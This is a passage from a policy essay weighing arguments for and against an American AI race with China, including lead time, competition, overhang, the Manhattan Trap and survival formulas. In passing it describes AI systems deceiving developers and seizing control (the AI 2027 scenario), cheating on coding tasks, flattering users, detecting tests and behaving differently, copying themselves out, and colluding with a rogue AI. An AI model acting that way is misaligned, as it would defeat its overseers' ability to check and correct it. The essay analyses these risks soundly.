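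According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The Chinese foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering. The state-run Global Times dismissed his essay as a veiled call to contain China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). It is difficult to ask a rival for cooperation while calling for limits on its chip supply in the same essay, though China's public statements don't settle what it would accept in private.

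Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns the proposal into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), and pacing the frontier. Under such a law, using the lead for safety would no longer depend on each company's goodwill. Amodei still opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, AI has great benefits and can be built safely, and "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He supports coordination with China and welcomes a new hotline for reporting AI incidents, but he wants to keep the export controls.

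Mowshowitz replied on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The question is useful because someone who opposes a pause only because China might win should say yes. Anyone who would still oppose it must think the benefits of going ahead are worth the remaining risk, and needs to defend that view separately.

### The slowdown ending of "AI 2027"

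"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows the same logic in a story with two endings. A fictional American company called OpenBrain is a few months ahead of its Chinese rival when its researchers find signs that their most capable AI is misaligned. In one ending, the people in charge keep going because they fear losing their lead, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, they restrict the system, confirm that it has been deceiving them, and shut it down. They then go back to an older model and train new systems whose written reasoning people can follow.

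A lead of a few months would not normally be long enough for this delay. In the story, the American government gives OpenBrain the compute of other American developers, which lets it pull ahead again afterward. America's advantage in chips therefore gives the company extra time, and it no longer has to worry about competitors at home.

The slowdown ending also depends on luck. The researchers catch the deception before it is too late, and the alignment problem turns out to be solvable in the time they have. Humanity survives, but its freedom is less secure because a small group of officials and executives controls superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors made clear that they were not recommending this ending.

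One of those co-authors, Eli Lifland, thinks America's real lead is far too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. If the work took five years, for example, even a 12-month lead would cover only a fifth of it. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks America should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

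Lifland therefore accepts the lead-time argument as a fallback. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and nobody has good evidence about that. A large lead could help a great deal if the work takes a year or two, but if it takes a decade, even the lead in Anthropic's best scenario would run out long before the work was done.

### Can America keep a lead and spend it?

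Being ahead also makes everyone else go faster. In Part 2 Amodei concedes a "real tension", since a leading company has more influence over how others behave but "also accelerates the field". He defends Anthropic by pointing to its record, including occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its commercial lead, though this is the company's own assessment of itself. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic could still set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks it would work less well.

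Another objection is that time spent on safety uses up a lead that supporters also want for deterring China, bargaining with it and allowing for delays. Once the company in the running example has waited six months, it has only six left for those purposes.

One reply is that a growing lead would allow some delay. Suppose America is 12 months ahead and China advances at half its speed. If America didn't slow down, the gap would grow by six months each year. America could therefore stop for six months of every year and remain 12 months ahead. Anthropic expects the lead to grow in roughly this way, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods. But pausing without losing ground works only while export controls hold and Chinese developers can't find another way to keep up.

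ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a better reply, arguing that Chinese developers save effort by following American ones. They distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and pick up leaked ideas. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't do this. If America slows down, China has less to follow, so it slows down too.

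Suppose that each month of American delay shortens the lead by only half a month. The company that starts 12 months ahead and waits six is then still nine months ahead. The company that starts two months ahead loses its lead after four months. The rival then has nobody left to follow, so each further month of delay puts the company a full month behind. If it waits six months, it ends up two months behind, compared with four if every month of delay had shortened the lead by a full month. A small lead therefore allows a delay longer than the lead itself, but still not a long one.

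ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or on automated AI research to shrink America's lead without eliminating it. Delaying public releases would probably leave the true lead about the same, and might even widen it. But release delays do less than any other form of slowdown to address loss of control inside a company.

Anyone who uses this reply must also accept the objection about acceleration. If China slows down when America does, some of China's speed comes from America, and racing harder gains America less of a lead than it seems to.

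### A lead in what, and for what?

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and he wants the United States to be able to deter attacks. But he objects that Amodei never says clearly what America should lead in. America might have the best model for difficult mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters strategically when it changes what one side can do to the other, as when one country can launch cyberattacks that the other can't detect or recover from. Being 12 months ahead on a general ranking of models doesn't show that a country has that kind of advantage.

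He also asks how large the lead has to be and how long it would last, since a rival's next release might erase it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* raises a related doubt by pointing to electricity, which took decades to transform armed forces and did so mostly through communication, transport and logistics. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government to be able to deploy a new AI capability within weeks.

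If ChinAI is right, a few months' delay would do America little military harm, and it could safely slow down more than Amodei allows. But it would also have less reason to fear a Chinese lead. If Anthropic is right, a lead is much more valuable, and governments will be less willing to give it up by slowing down. The lead-time argument works best between these two views, where falling behind is harmful enough to avoid but a smaller lead still feels safe.

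Finally, Bauschard asks what the lead is for. Like Aschenbrenner, he fears that an overwhelming American lead would tempt China to disrupt the American effort while it still could, and he adds that China might act against Taiwan. A lead meant only to allow six months of testing wouldn't have to be overwhelming. But in Anthropic's preferred scenario, America is up to 24 months ahead and its lead is still growing, so China would have no reason to think America would stop there.

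## The argument that competition itself makes AI safer

Unlike the lead-time argument, the competition argument doesn't depend on America being well ahead, and some of its supporters would prefer that nobody had a large lead. Their reasons are independent of each other, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

### Getting through the guesswork sooner

Sarah Kreps thinks the period leading up to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the think tank RAND, she calls this period the "pre-AGI zone". Governments know that powerful AI is coming, but they can't tell how close a rival is to building it, what the rival intends, or what would provoke it.

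Kreps starts from the security dilemma, as the political scientist Robert Jervis described it. When a state arms itself for defence, other states often can't tell that defence is the purpose, so they arm too and everyone ends up less safe. In the worst case, a government attacks now rather than face a stronger enemy later. Kreps thinks the problem is worse for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because a government can count missiles but can't easily see progress in a rival's data and code.

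Faster development would end this period sooner. AGI could then reduce misunderstanding by helping governments forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Kreps imagines separate American and Chinese simulation systems that share some assumptions and testing methods. If leaders on both sides saw similar forecasts of a crisis, they would be less likely to go to war by mistake.

But she doesn't defend the race in its present form. She assumes that governments and companies will be open enough to track one another's test results and computing power, and she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than as a secret weapon. She admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. She proposes building openness in steps, for instance by tracking chips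 and energy use. That would help, but Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and frequently wrong, so a government could have its rival's test results and still misjudge the balance of power.

Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and her argument is much stronger if that is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pre-AGI zone carries a 1% chance of a great-power war each year. Over 20 years, the total chance is about 18%. If racing cuts the period to five years without changing the yearly risk, the total falls to about 5%. If racing also raises the yearly risk to 4%, the total is still about 18%. But if AGI is only three years away and racing cuts the wait to two, a 50% increase in the yearly risk, to 1.5%, is enough to cancel the benefit.

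Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the next chapter that competition raises the risk because developers cut corners and automated military systems could react to each other so quickly that they start a "flash war" before any human understands what is happening. He also expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, so speeding up would save little time. The editors think the disagreement depends largely on whether he is right about competitive pressure and whether that pressure makes openness less likely.

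Kreps's historical example is also a problem for her argument. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to show what happens when rivals are unsure of each other. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so both sides had one for most of that period. Brundage attributes the later, somewhat stable balance to years of strategic thinking, diplomacy and contact between the two militaries. If he is right, the arrival of AGI might start a new period of guesswork about superintelligence.

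One can also accept Kreps's diagnosis without wanting more speed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, shares her concern about the transition but recommends mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for the unstable period however fast AI advances. Kreps's chapter also doesn't address the risk that AI escapes human control, which could rise even if speed reduces the risk of war.

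### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can spread good safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that a company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers, and its competitors copy it to avoid losing theirs. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. He says many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens through many small, separate decisions.

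There is some evidence for this besides his own account. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that within days of Anthropic promising outside evaluators continuing access, OpenAI made the same commitment. But Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the companies have not given evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

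Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. His more serious objection is that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages its competitors to race too. Whether this is a good trade depends on how safe the "top" is, and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. If the industry's best practices couldn't control a superintelligence, having every company adopt them a year earlier would do little good, especially if superintelligence also arrived a year earlier.

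Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and offers the race to the top as a way to counteract it. So far the race to the bottom seems stronger wherever safety work slows a company down. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that lets them relax their safeguards if others do. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back a model gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. Giving outside evaluators access sets a company back much less, so competitors can copy that practice more easily.

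The race-to-the-top argument also applies more to companies than to countries. OpenAI and Anthropic recruit from the same pool of engineers, so each has reason to care why candidates choose the other. Chinese developers probably feel much less of this pressure, although they can still use safety methods that American companies publish.

### A balance of power

Theorists of international politics have long argued that states are safer when none can dominate the rest. Applied to AI, the idea is that several countries or companies with comparable systems would keep one another in check. If one tried to seize power, the others could resist, and if one lost control of its AI, the others would have systems strong enough to help contain it.

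Parts of this argument appear in AI companies' writing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay by Altman, predicts that wider access to AI will bring "decentralized power" and warns that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm. Amodei thinks well-directed AI will be among the best defences against AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously.

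The balance might not require equally good AI. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had fallen behind. That country could use decoys and keep important systems off networks, and an attacker could never rehearse a first strike under real conditions. If he is right, whichever of China and the United States fell behind could still prevent the other from dictating terms.

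Smaller companies make a commercial version of the argument against slowing down. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, predicts that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market after an industry-wide freeze. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, also thinks a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the leaders' advantage. Both speak for developers that want to catch up, and their argument is about market share, not survival. But if AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, control of the market could also bring political power.

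The obvious objection is that every extra developer is another chance of an accident. Suppose there are $n$ developers, each with an independent chance $p$ of an accident that would kill everyone if nobody contained it, and suppose the others manage to contain a fraction $c$ of such accidents. The chance of extinction is then

$1 - (1 - p(1 - c))^n$

Suppose, as an invented figure, that each developer has a 5% chance of causing an accident that leads to extinction unless another developer contains it. A single developer then creates a 5% risk of extinction, because nobody else can contain its accident. Five developers who can't contain one another's accidents create a risk of about 23%. If they can contain four out of five accidents, the risk falls to about 5%, roughly the same as with one developer.

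Nobody knows whether they could do that well. Developers use similar methods and sometimes train on one another's outputs, so their systems may share the same flaws. If one company's AI turned against it, the AIs meant to contain it might fail too, or even cooperate with it. The calculation also leaves out how competition might affect each developer's caution, which formal models of races examine.

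Misuse is even harder to counter with a balance of power. The threat of retaliation can deter a government, but it may not deter a small terrorist group, and a defender's equally good AI might not stop a new disease before it spread. Fearon himself sees the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups as a bigger threat than war between great powers. Having more developers would probably increase this threat, because terrorists would need only one with weak safeguards.

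The balance-of-power argument also conflicts with the dominance argument because it depends on strong rivals, whom dominance requires defeating. After an outright American victory, no other country could correct American mistakes or resist an American government that abused its power. Rendall and colleagues say a decisive advantage could move the world from anarchy to hierarchy, meaning from independent states to a world with a ruler. Supporters of dominance hope that such a ruler would stop others from building dangerous AI, while supporters of a balance consider the ruler's existence the danger.

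One could favor both American dominance over China and competition among American companies. Those companies might catch one another's errors, but they would be a weak check on the government they all answer to. A balance of power could also be short-lived if a rapid intelligence explosion turned a small lead into a decisive one. The argument for competition is more persuasive about preventing tyranny than about preventing extinction, because resisting a rival's ambitions is more familiar than containing its superintelligence.

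### The overhang argument

The overhang argument is that holding AI back now may cause a larger and more dangerous jump later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean capability that leading developers could quickly add, mainly by training with more compute, if they chose to and nobody stopped them. *Pause For Thought*, an October 2023 review of a debate about pausing AI, describes the worry that chips would keep improving during a pause and every company would rush to use them when it ended. Developers would then get one sudden leap instead of a series of smaller steps, each of which would have given them a chance to find and fix problems.

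Altman made the argument in his February 2023 essay, reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought it would be safest if AGI arrived soon and the later takeoff, the move from AGI to much more powerful systems, was slow. An early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", the accumulated chips that could make a takeoff dangerous, and he thought it would also make coordination easier. *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* objects that his own efforts to get far more chips built conflict with this reasoning.

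He now puts more emphasis on slowing down. In February 2026 he said progress inside the leading companies was faster than he had anticipated, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). In July he told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted by Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, and in September he backed Amodei's pacing plan. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches AI that can improve itself. He may not have given up the overhang argument, though. In the 2023 essay he already expected that developers would need to slow down at critical moments, so he may still think it was right to hurry early on.

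Evidence from other technologies is mostly against the argument. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* answers "No." One reader replied that AI may be unusual, because compute could be its main bottleneck and would get cheaper even during a pause. Another possible exception, raised in the LessWrong discussion of the piece, is the American navy between the world wars. Total tonnage figures seem to show an overhang there, and perhaps in the Italian navy, but not in those of the other great powers.

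The economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect might be. In the paper's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute for research doubles the speed of progress. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Suppose a company pauses for a year at the start, then resumes using half its compute for capability research. By Gan's equations, the remaining work takes about 11 months, so the pause delays reaching that second level by only about five months, and the last stage goes about a third faster than it would have without the pause.

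This is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that the pause was a mistake. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people often confuse the claim that an overhang makes a pause less helpful with the claim that it makes a pause harmful. In the example, the company loses more than half of the delay it hoped for, but it still gets a year for safety research before it goes further. It would be better off without the pause only if the faster final stage does more harm than that research does good.

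Regulators could also stop the company from using all its extra chips at once. Gan shows that if the company used one eighth of its compute instead of half for capability research after the pause, it would repeat its original path exactly a year late. It could use the spare chips for safety research, but someone would have to check how it was using them.

Checking is harder between rival countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country six months behind the leader that secretly breaks an agreement to pause. At the start of the pause it would need 12 months to catch up, but two years later it would have so many more chips that it would need less than six. Because compute grows, the two countries in his example can sustain a voluntary pause for only about 19 months, or about 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, but they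 suggest that an agreement to pause should also limit the growth of compute, or at least make secret development much easier to detect.

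## The case against racing

Supporters of dominance, lead time and competition mostly disagree about who should be ahead. Critics of racing think rushing is the bigger danger, whoever leads. Their most ambitious argument starts from premises that supporters of racing already accept.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, were answering calls for an American crash programme on the model of the atomic bomb. They don't try to settle whether superintelligence is coming or how hard it would be to control. They ask what would have to be true for a race to make sense, and what else would follow if it were. Their argument runs roughly like this:

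1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage. Otherwise a country could afford to come second.
2. States care most about their own survival, and their leaders understand what superintelligence could do. Otherwise nobody would be racing.
3. A rival that saw America about to finish would therefore expect to lose its independence, and might attack first.
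4. An AI system that could overpower any army could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. To be so far ahead of everyone else's AI, it would probably have to improve very quickly, and control methods are least likely to keep up when that happens.
5. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in command of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.
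6. A state that races therefore has to get past a war, a loss of control and a seizure of power at home before it can enjoy having won. Every state would be better off if none of them raced.

Someone who rejects the first premise escapes the argument, but also gives up the main reason for racing.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America might avoid provoking an attack, and find a problem with each. If its rivals didn't understand what it was building, they wouldn't be racing, and America wouldn't need to race either. The project would be hard to keep secret, because an effort on that scale would need huge data centres that other countries could easily see. And if rivals held off because they thought they could still win, the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. This last problem weakens the lead-time argument, because a lead long enough to allow for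 safety work may also be long enough to frighten a rival into attacking.

Spying creates a similar problem. America won't get far ahead if China can steal the results. But locking the work away in a few heavily guarded sites would give China more reason to attack and fewer places to hit. Even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, see reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war.

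The fifth step concerns freedom rather than survival. Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that a world led by a democratic America would be better than one led by China or Russia. But they argue that building a system quickly, in secret and without public input is a poor way to protect democracy. Their argument about survival is based on war and loss of control.

### If superintelligence is only somewhat decisive

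Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would need a sudden leap. If AI improved gradually, rivals could build their own, or see the advantage coming and interfere early. But there are possibilities between a decisive advantage and none. For example, superintelligence might give its owner much better cyberweapons and a faster-growing economy, but no way to stop nuclear retaliation.

In that case, the danger of war shrinks a good deal. A country whose nuclear deterrent still works has less reason to gamble on an attack, although its leaders could misjudge the situation. Loss of control becomes less likely if progress is slower, but it could be just as deadly. An AI could release a disease that kills billions of people without being able to find a single missile submarine. The danger of a small group taking over its own country may hardly shrink, since that would require much less capability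 than disarming China.

The argument is therefore less conclusive. A state might gain something from being ahead without provoking a war, and racing could be in its interest if the risk of losing control were small enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) exclude this case by definition, because competition for a lesser advantage has no finish line and the losers can catch up. This is partly a choice about what to call a race. But if the losers can catch up, coming second doesn't threaten their survival, and the remaining case for racing rests on wealth or power. A weaker first premise leaves some national reasons to race, but it removes most of the reasons to think that racing would help humanity survive.

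### What the later papers add

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who later wrote the triple-risk paper with Rendall, also begin by accepting their opponents' premises that AGI is feasible soon, that it would bring a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who has it, and that other countries are racing or likely to. They argue that the winner would still face at least five separate dangers, each of which could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm.

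Three of the dangers are familiar: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, and a war to stop a rival from completing its AI. The other two could happen even if nobody meant harm and no AI rebelled. Rapid change could damage one institution after another until society could no longer recover from the next shock. Or people could keep handing decisions to obedient AI systems because their competitors did, until nobody could take the decisions back.

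Solving alignment would remove only the danger of takeover by misaligned AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five dangers has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe without a race and a 6% chance with one. The total risk is about 14% without a race and 27% with one. If the racers solved alignment completely, their risk would fall to about 22%, which is still higher than the 14% risk without a race, even with alignment unsolved.

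The dangers may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede, for instance, that catastrophic misuse might become more likely if takeover by misaligned AI turned out to be unrealistic. Their list is a strong reason to expect terrible outcomes from a race, but only some of those outcomes would threaten human survival. Even 100 million deaths would be only a little over 1% of humanity.

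Opponents of racing also point out that many protections aren't technical. Legislatures need time to debate, institutions need time to adapt, and the United States and China would need time to agree on how the loser of a race could feel safe. Better AI might help with some of this, but faster AI research wouldn't speed up diplomacy by the same amount. The danger also wouldn't end when someone reached AGI, because a more powerful successor might behave badly even if the first system behaved well.

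Rendall and colleagues bring the debate into international relations, where they think any analysis that leaves out loss of control over AI is "drastically incomplete". They add that America might lose the race, a risk that enthusiasts for racing tend to overlook. If American racing persuaded China to race too, and China won, the people who most fear Chinese rule would have helped bring it about.

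### How haste makes losing control more likely

Racing could make AI less safe in at least four ways, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

The simplest is less testing. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares the reports that companies publish when they release new models. By 2025 these reports typically described outside testing lasting a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Better procedures could explain some of the change, but Brundage answers that they should also have caught more faults before release. Yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems.

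This is suggestive, though he doesn't count the faults before and after. It is also evidence about competition among American companies. A race between countries might add to the pressure on those companies, but it could also reduce that pressure if the government merged their projects.

Security takes time and money too. Brundage cites RAND experts who judged in 2024 that the leading companies were years away from reliably stopping the most capable state hackers, even though the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A stolen model could end up with people who take less care. Weak security could also help a misaligned AI copy itself onto outside computers.

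A company in a hurry also has reason to let AI build AI sooner. Rendall and colleagues say that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. The more work these agents do, and the faster they do it, the less of it people can check. A generation of models with a hidden flaw could pass it on to the next.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true but think it is a reason to go slower, since a slower world would reach the same models later and have longer to learn from each. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before a more capable one replaces it, so they get half as much safety work out of it. This assumes, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, that other things are equal. A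 government that raced could in principle spend more on safety to make up for the lost time, but the two philosophers expect the opposite, because competitors would want most of their staff and AI systems working on capabilities.

Finally, people under pressure may discount warning signs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Developers have a "safety range", meaning the most capable AI they could handle safely, and a "capability frontier", meaning the most capable AI they have built. Development is unsafe once the frontier passes the range. Tests may show that this is about to happen, but they help only if the developers can stop. A race makes stopping harder, so it lowers the value of much existing safety research, including tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden aims.

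Real warnings would also be ambiguous. According to Rendall and colleagues, leading AI systems can frequently tell when developers are testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A good result is therefore less reassuring than it looks, and a bad one is easy to explain away. Suppose a company's researchers think there is a 5% chance that a new model is hiding its aims. If stopping for a month to investigate would do the company little harm, its executives may agree. If they believe the delay could lose them the race, they will probably want much stronger evidence. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials could come to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

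This seems the most serious of the four because it can make the remedies for the other three ineffective. A company can buy more testing and better security, but neither helps if nobody will act on a bad result. This is also the hardest to demonstrate in advance, since nobody has yet had to make such decisions about a superintelligence.

### How far the critics would go

Brundage, like Rendall and colleagues, makes the mildest version of the case against racing. They want countries to race less and cooperate first. Brundage says competition has many benefits, but he objects to unbridled competition and would replace it with "competitive coexistence". This would mean shared minimum standards, inspections to check that countries meet them, and rewards and penalties to make joining worthwhile. He thinks the United States and China could agree on keeping humans in charge of AI, protecting the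 most capable models from theft, and stopping AI from spreading the knowledge needed for biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

Brundage would rely on enforcement rather than trust. He would make access to the newest chips depend on compliance, perhaps with remote off-switches, and in extreme cases he would let a coalition threaten force. Someone could support all of these measures and still want America to stay ahead.

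Rendall and colleagues would start with an easier step, sharing alignment research. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. They cite the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If one country found a reliable way to align AI and published it, the others would probably adopt it. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about limits on capability, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

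A stricter view is that no country should build superintelligence for the sake of dominance. The physicist Max Tegmark holds this view and rejects the "entente" strategy that Amodei and RAND proposed. His *The AGI Entente Delusion* calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He has since also criticized parts of the AI safety community. The forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* draws on his division of that community into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". Many supporters of the lead-time argument would belong to that camp.

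Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could refuse to race for superintelligence without giving up on AI. It could still pursue a general technological lead and use AI in medicine and consumer products. They think a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI work, so a treaty could forbid it without restricting other AI work. Separating the two may be difficult, because the companies that sell AI models to the public are also trying to build superintelligence, with many of the same staff and data centres. Ordinary commercial competition could therefore take a country much of the way to superintelligence.

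Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the strongest position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the winner's nationality is irrelevant to survival because nobody now knows how to build a superintelligence that wouldn't kill everyone. One reason is that developers can reward an AI for what it does without knowing why it does it. Rendall and colleagues cite the book for the point that many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards.

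In the earlier accounting, this would put both $a$ and $c$ close to 100%, so winning would save nobody. But that calculation assumed that somebody wins. Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters more to prevent anyone from winning, and a race leaves less time to do that.

If the odds of extinction were much lower, the winner's nationality would still make no difference to survival, as long as both countries were equally careful. But people would then probably survive, and might be freer after an American victory. An American victory wouldn't have that benefit if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because everyone would die.

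Few of the other critics go this far. Rendall and colleagues say that none of the catastrophic scenarios is inevitable, and cite a 2023 review that found it hard to be extremely confident either way about misaligned, power-seeking AI. The weaker positions require only a risk of losing control that is large enough to outweigh what a race could gain.

### If the rival keeps going

The main reply to these arguments is that if America alone holds back, someone less careful may take the lead. Some of the evidence for this comes from the critics of racing themselves. Rendall and colleagues say that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, and that those who ignore safety may reach superintelligence first. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have afforded today's data centres,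 but only one would need to. A mathematical model from RAND also suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration, although its designers say it doesn't capture the full complexity of the race.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks rational. In it, America is about to build a superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and America considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A government that cares most about its own survival will choose the 10% risk.

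The same numbers lead to a different conclusion if the goal is human survival. If Chinese developers also had a 10% chance of losing control, American restraint would leave a 2% risk of extinction (10% of 20%), compared with 10% if America went ahead. The two risks would be equal only if Chinese developers had a 50% chance of losing control. In this example, fear of Chinese rule justifies racing much more than fear of Chinese carelessness does. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite side of a similar choice when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

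Katzke and Futerman argue that the 20% isn't fixed. If inspections and agreements brought it below 10%, America would do better to hold back even by its own standards, and China could reason the same way. They therefore call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Inspections would only have to make cheating unlikely enough that neither side felt it had to cheat first.

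The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that American restraint would make China less likely to race. In their illustrative scoring, a country that holds back while its rival races does worse than one that also races. They don't say what America should do if China were certain to race, dismissing that case as unrealistic because no country is guaranteed to race. That is fair, but a government has to decide before it knows what its rival will do, and it may have only months to change course if it guesses wrong.

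The critics' answer also depends on what leaders believe. Chinese and American leaders have good reason to hold back together if they think superintelligence would be both decisive and dangerous, and little reason to race if they think it would be neither. The difficult case is a leader who thinks it would be decisive but not dangerous. To that leader, racing looks better whatever the other side does, and an offer of mutual restraint looks like a trick or a mistake.

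Katzke and Futerman exclude such leaders by assuming that states are well informed. Trump seems close to being one, since he says that whoever wins AI wins and dismisses warnings about loss of control. Sharing alignment research and reports of AI systems that broke their developers' rules could help change the minds of leaders like him in Beijing and Washington, and a country would give up much less of its lead by doing this than by stopping on its own.

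## What models of races say about leads, hostility and safety

Whether racing makes human survival more likely depends on how much risk the race adds and how much it improves America's chance of being first. Nobody can measure either directly, so game theorists have modelled how careful each side would choose to be if it wanted both to win and to avoid a disaster. These models are useful for checking which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they aren't forecasts.

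### The survival sum

By the earlier accounting, racing changes humanity's chance of survival by

$d(c - a) - x$

Here $d$ is how much racing raises America's chance of being first, $a$ is the risk of extinction if America wins, $c$ is the risk if China wins, and $x$ is the risk that racing adds to both. If $a$ is 10%, $c$ is 20% and $d$ is 20 points, racing makes survival less likely when $x$ is more than two points. America's chance of being first without racing matters only because it limits $d$. A country that already has a 70% chance can't gain more than 30 points.

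This sum treats all surviving worlds as equally good. Suppose instead that a surviving world led by China is worth a fraction $w$ of one led by America, and let $p$ be America's chance of being first without racing. Racing is then worthwhile as long as the added risk stays below

$x^* = \dfrac{d\,[(1-a) - w(1-c)]}{(p+d) + w(1-p-d)}$

With $p$ at 70%, the threshold rises from two points to about 10.5 if a Chinese-led world is worth half as much, and to 20 if it is worth nothing. So two people who agree on every fact about AI safety can differ tenfold on how much danger is acceptable, because only one of them cares who rules.

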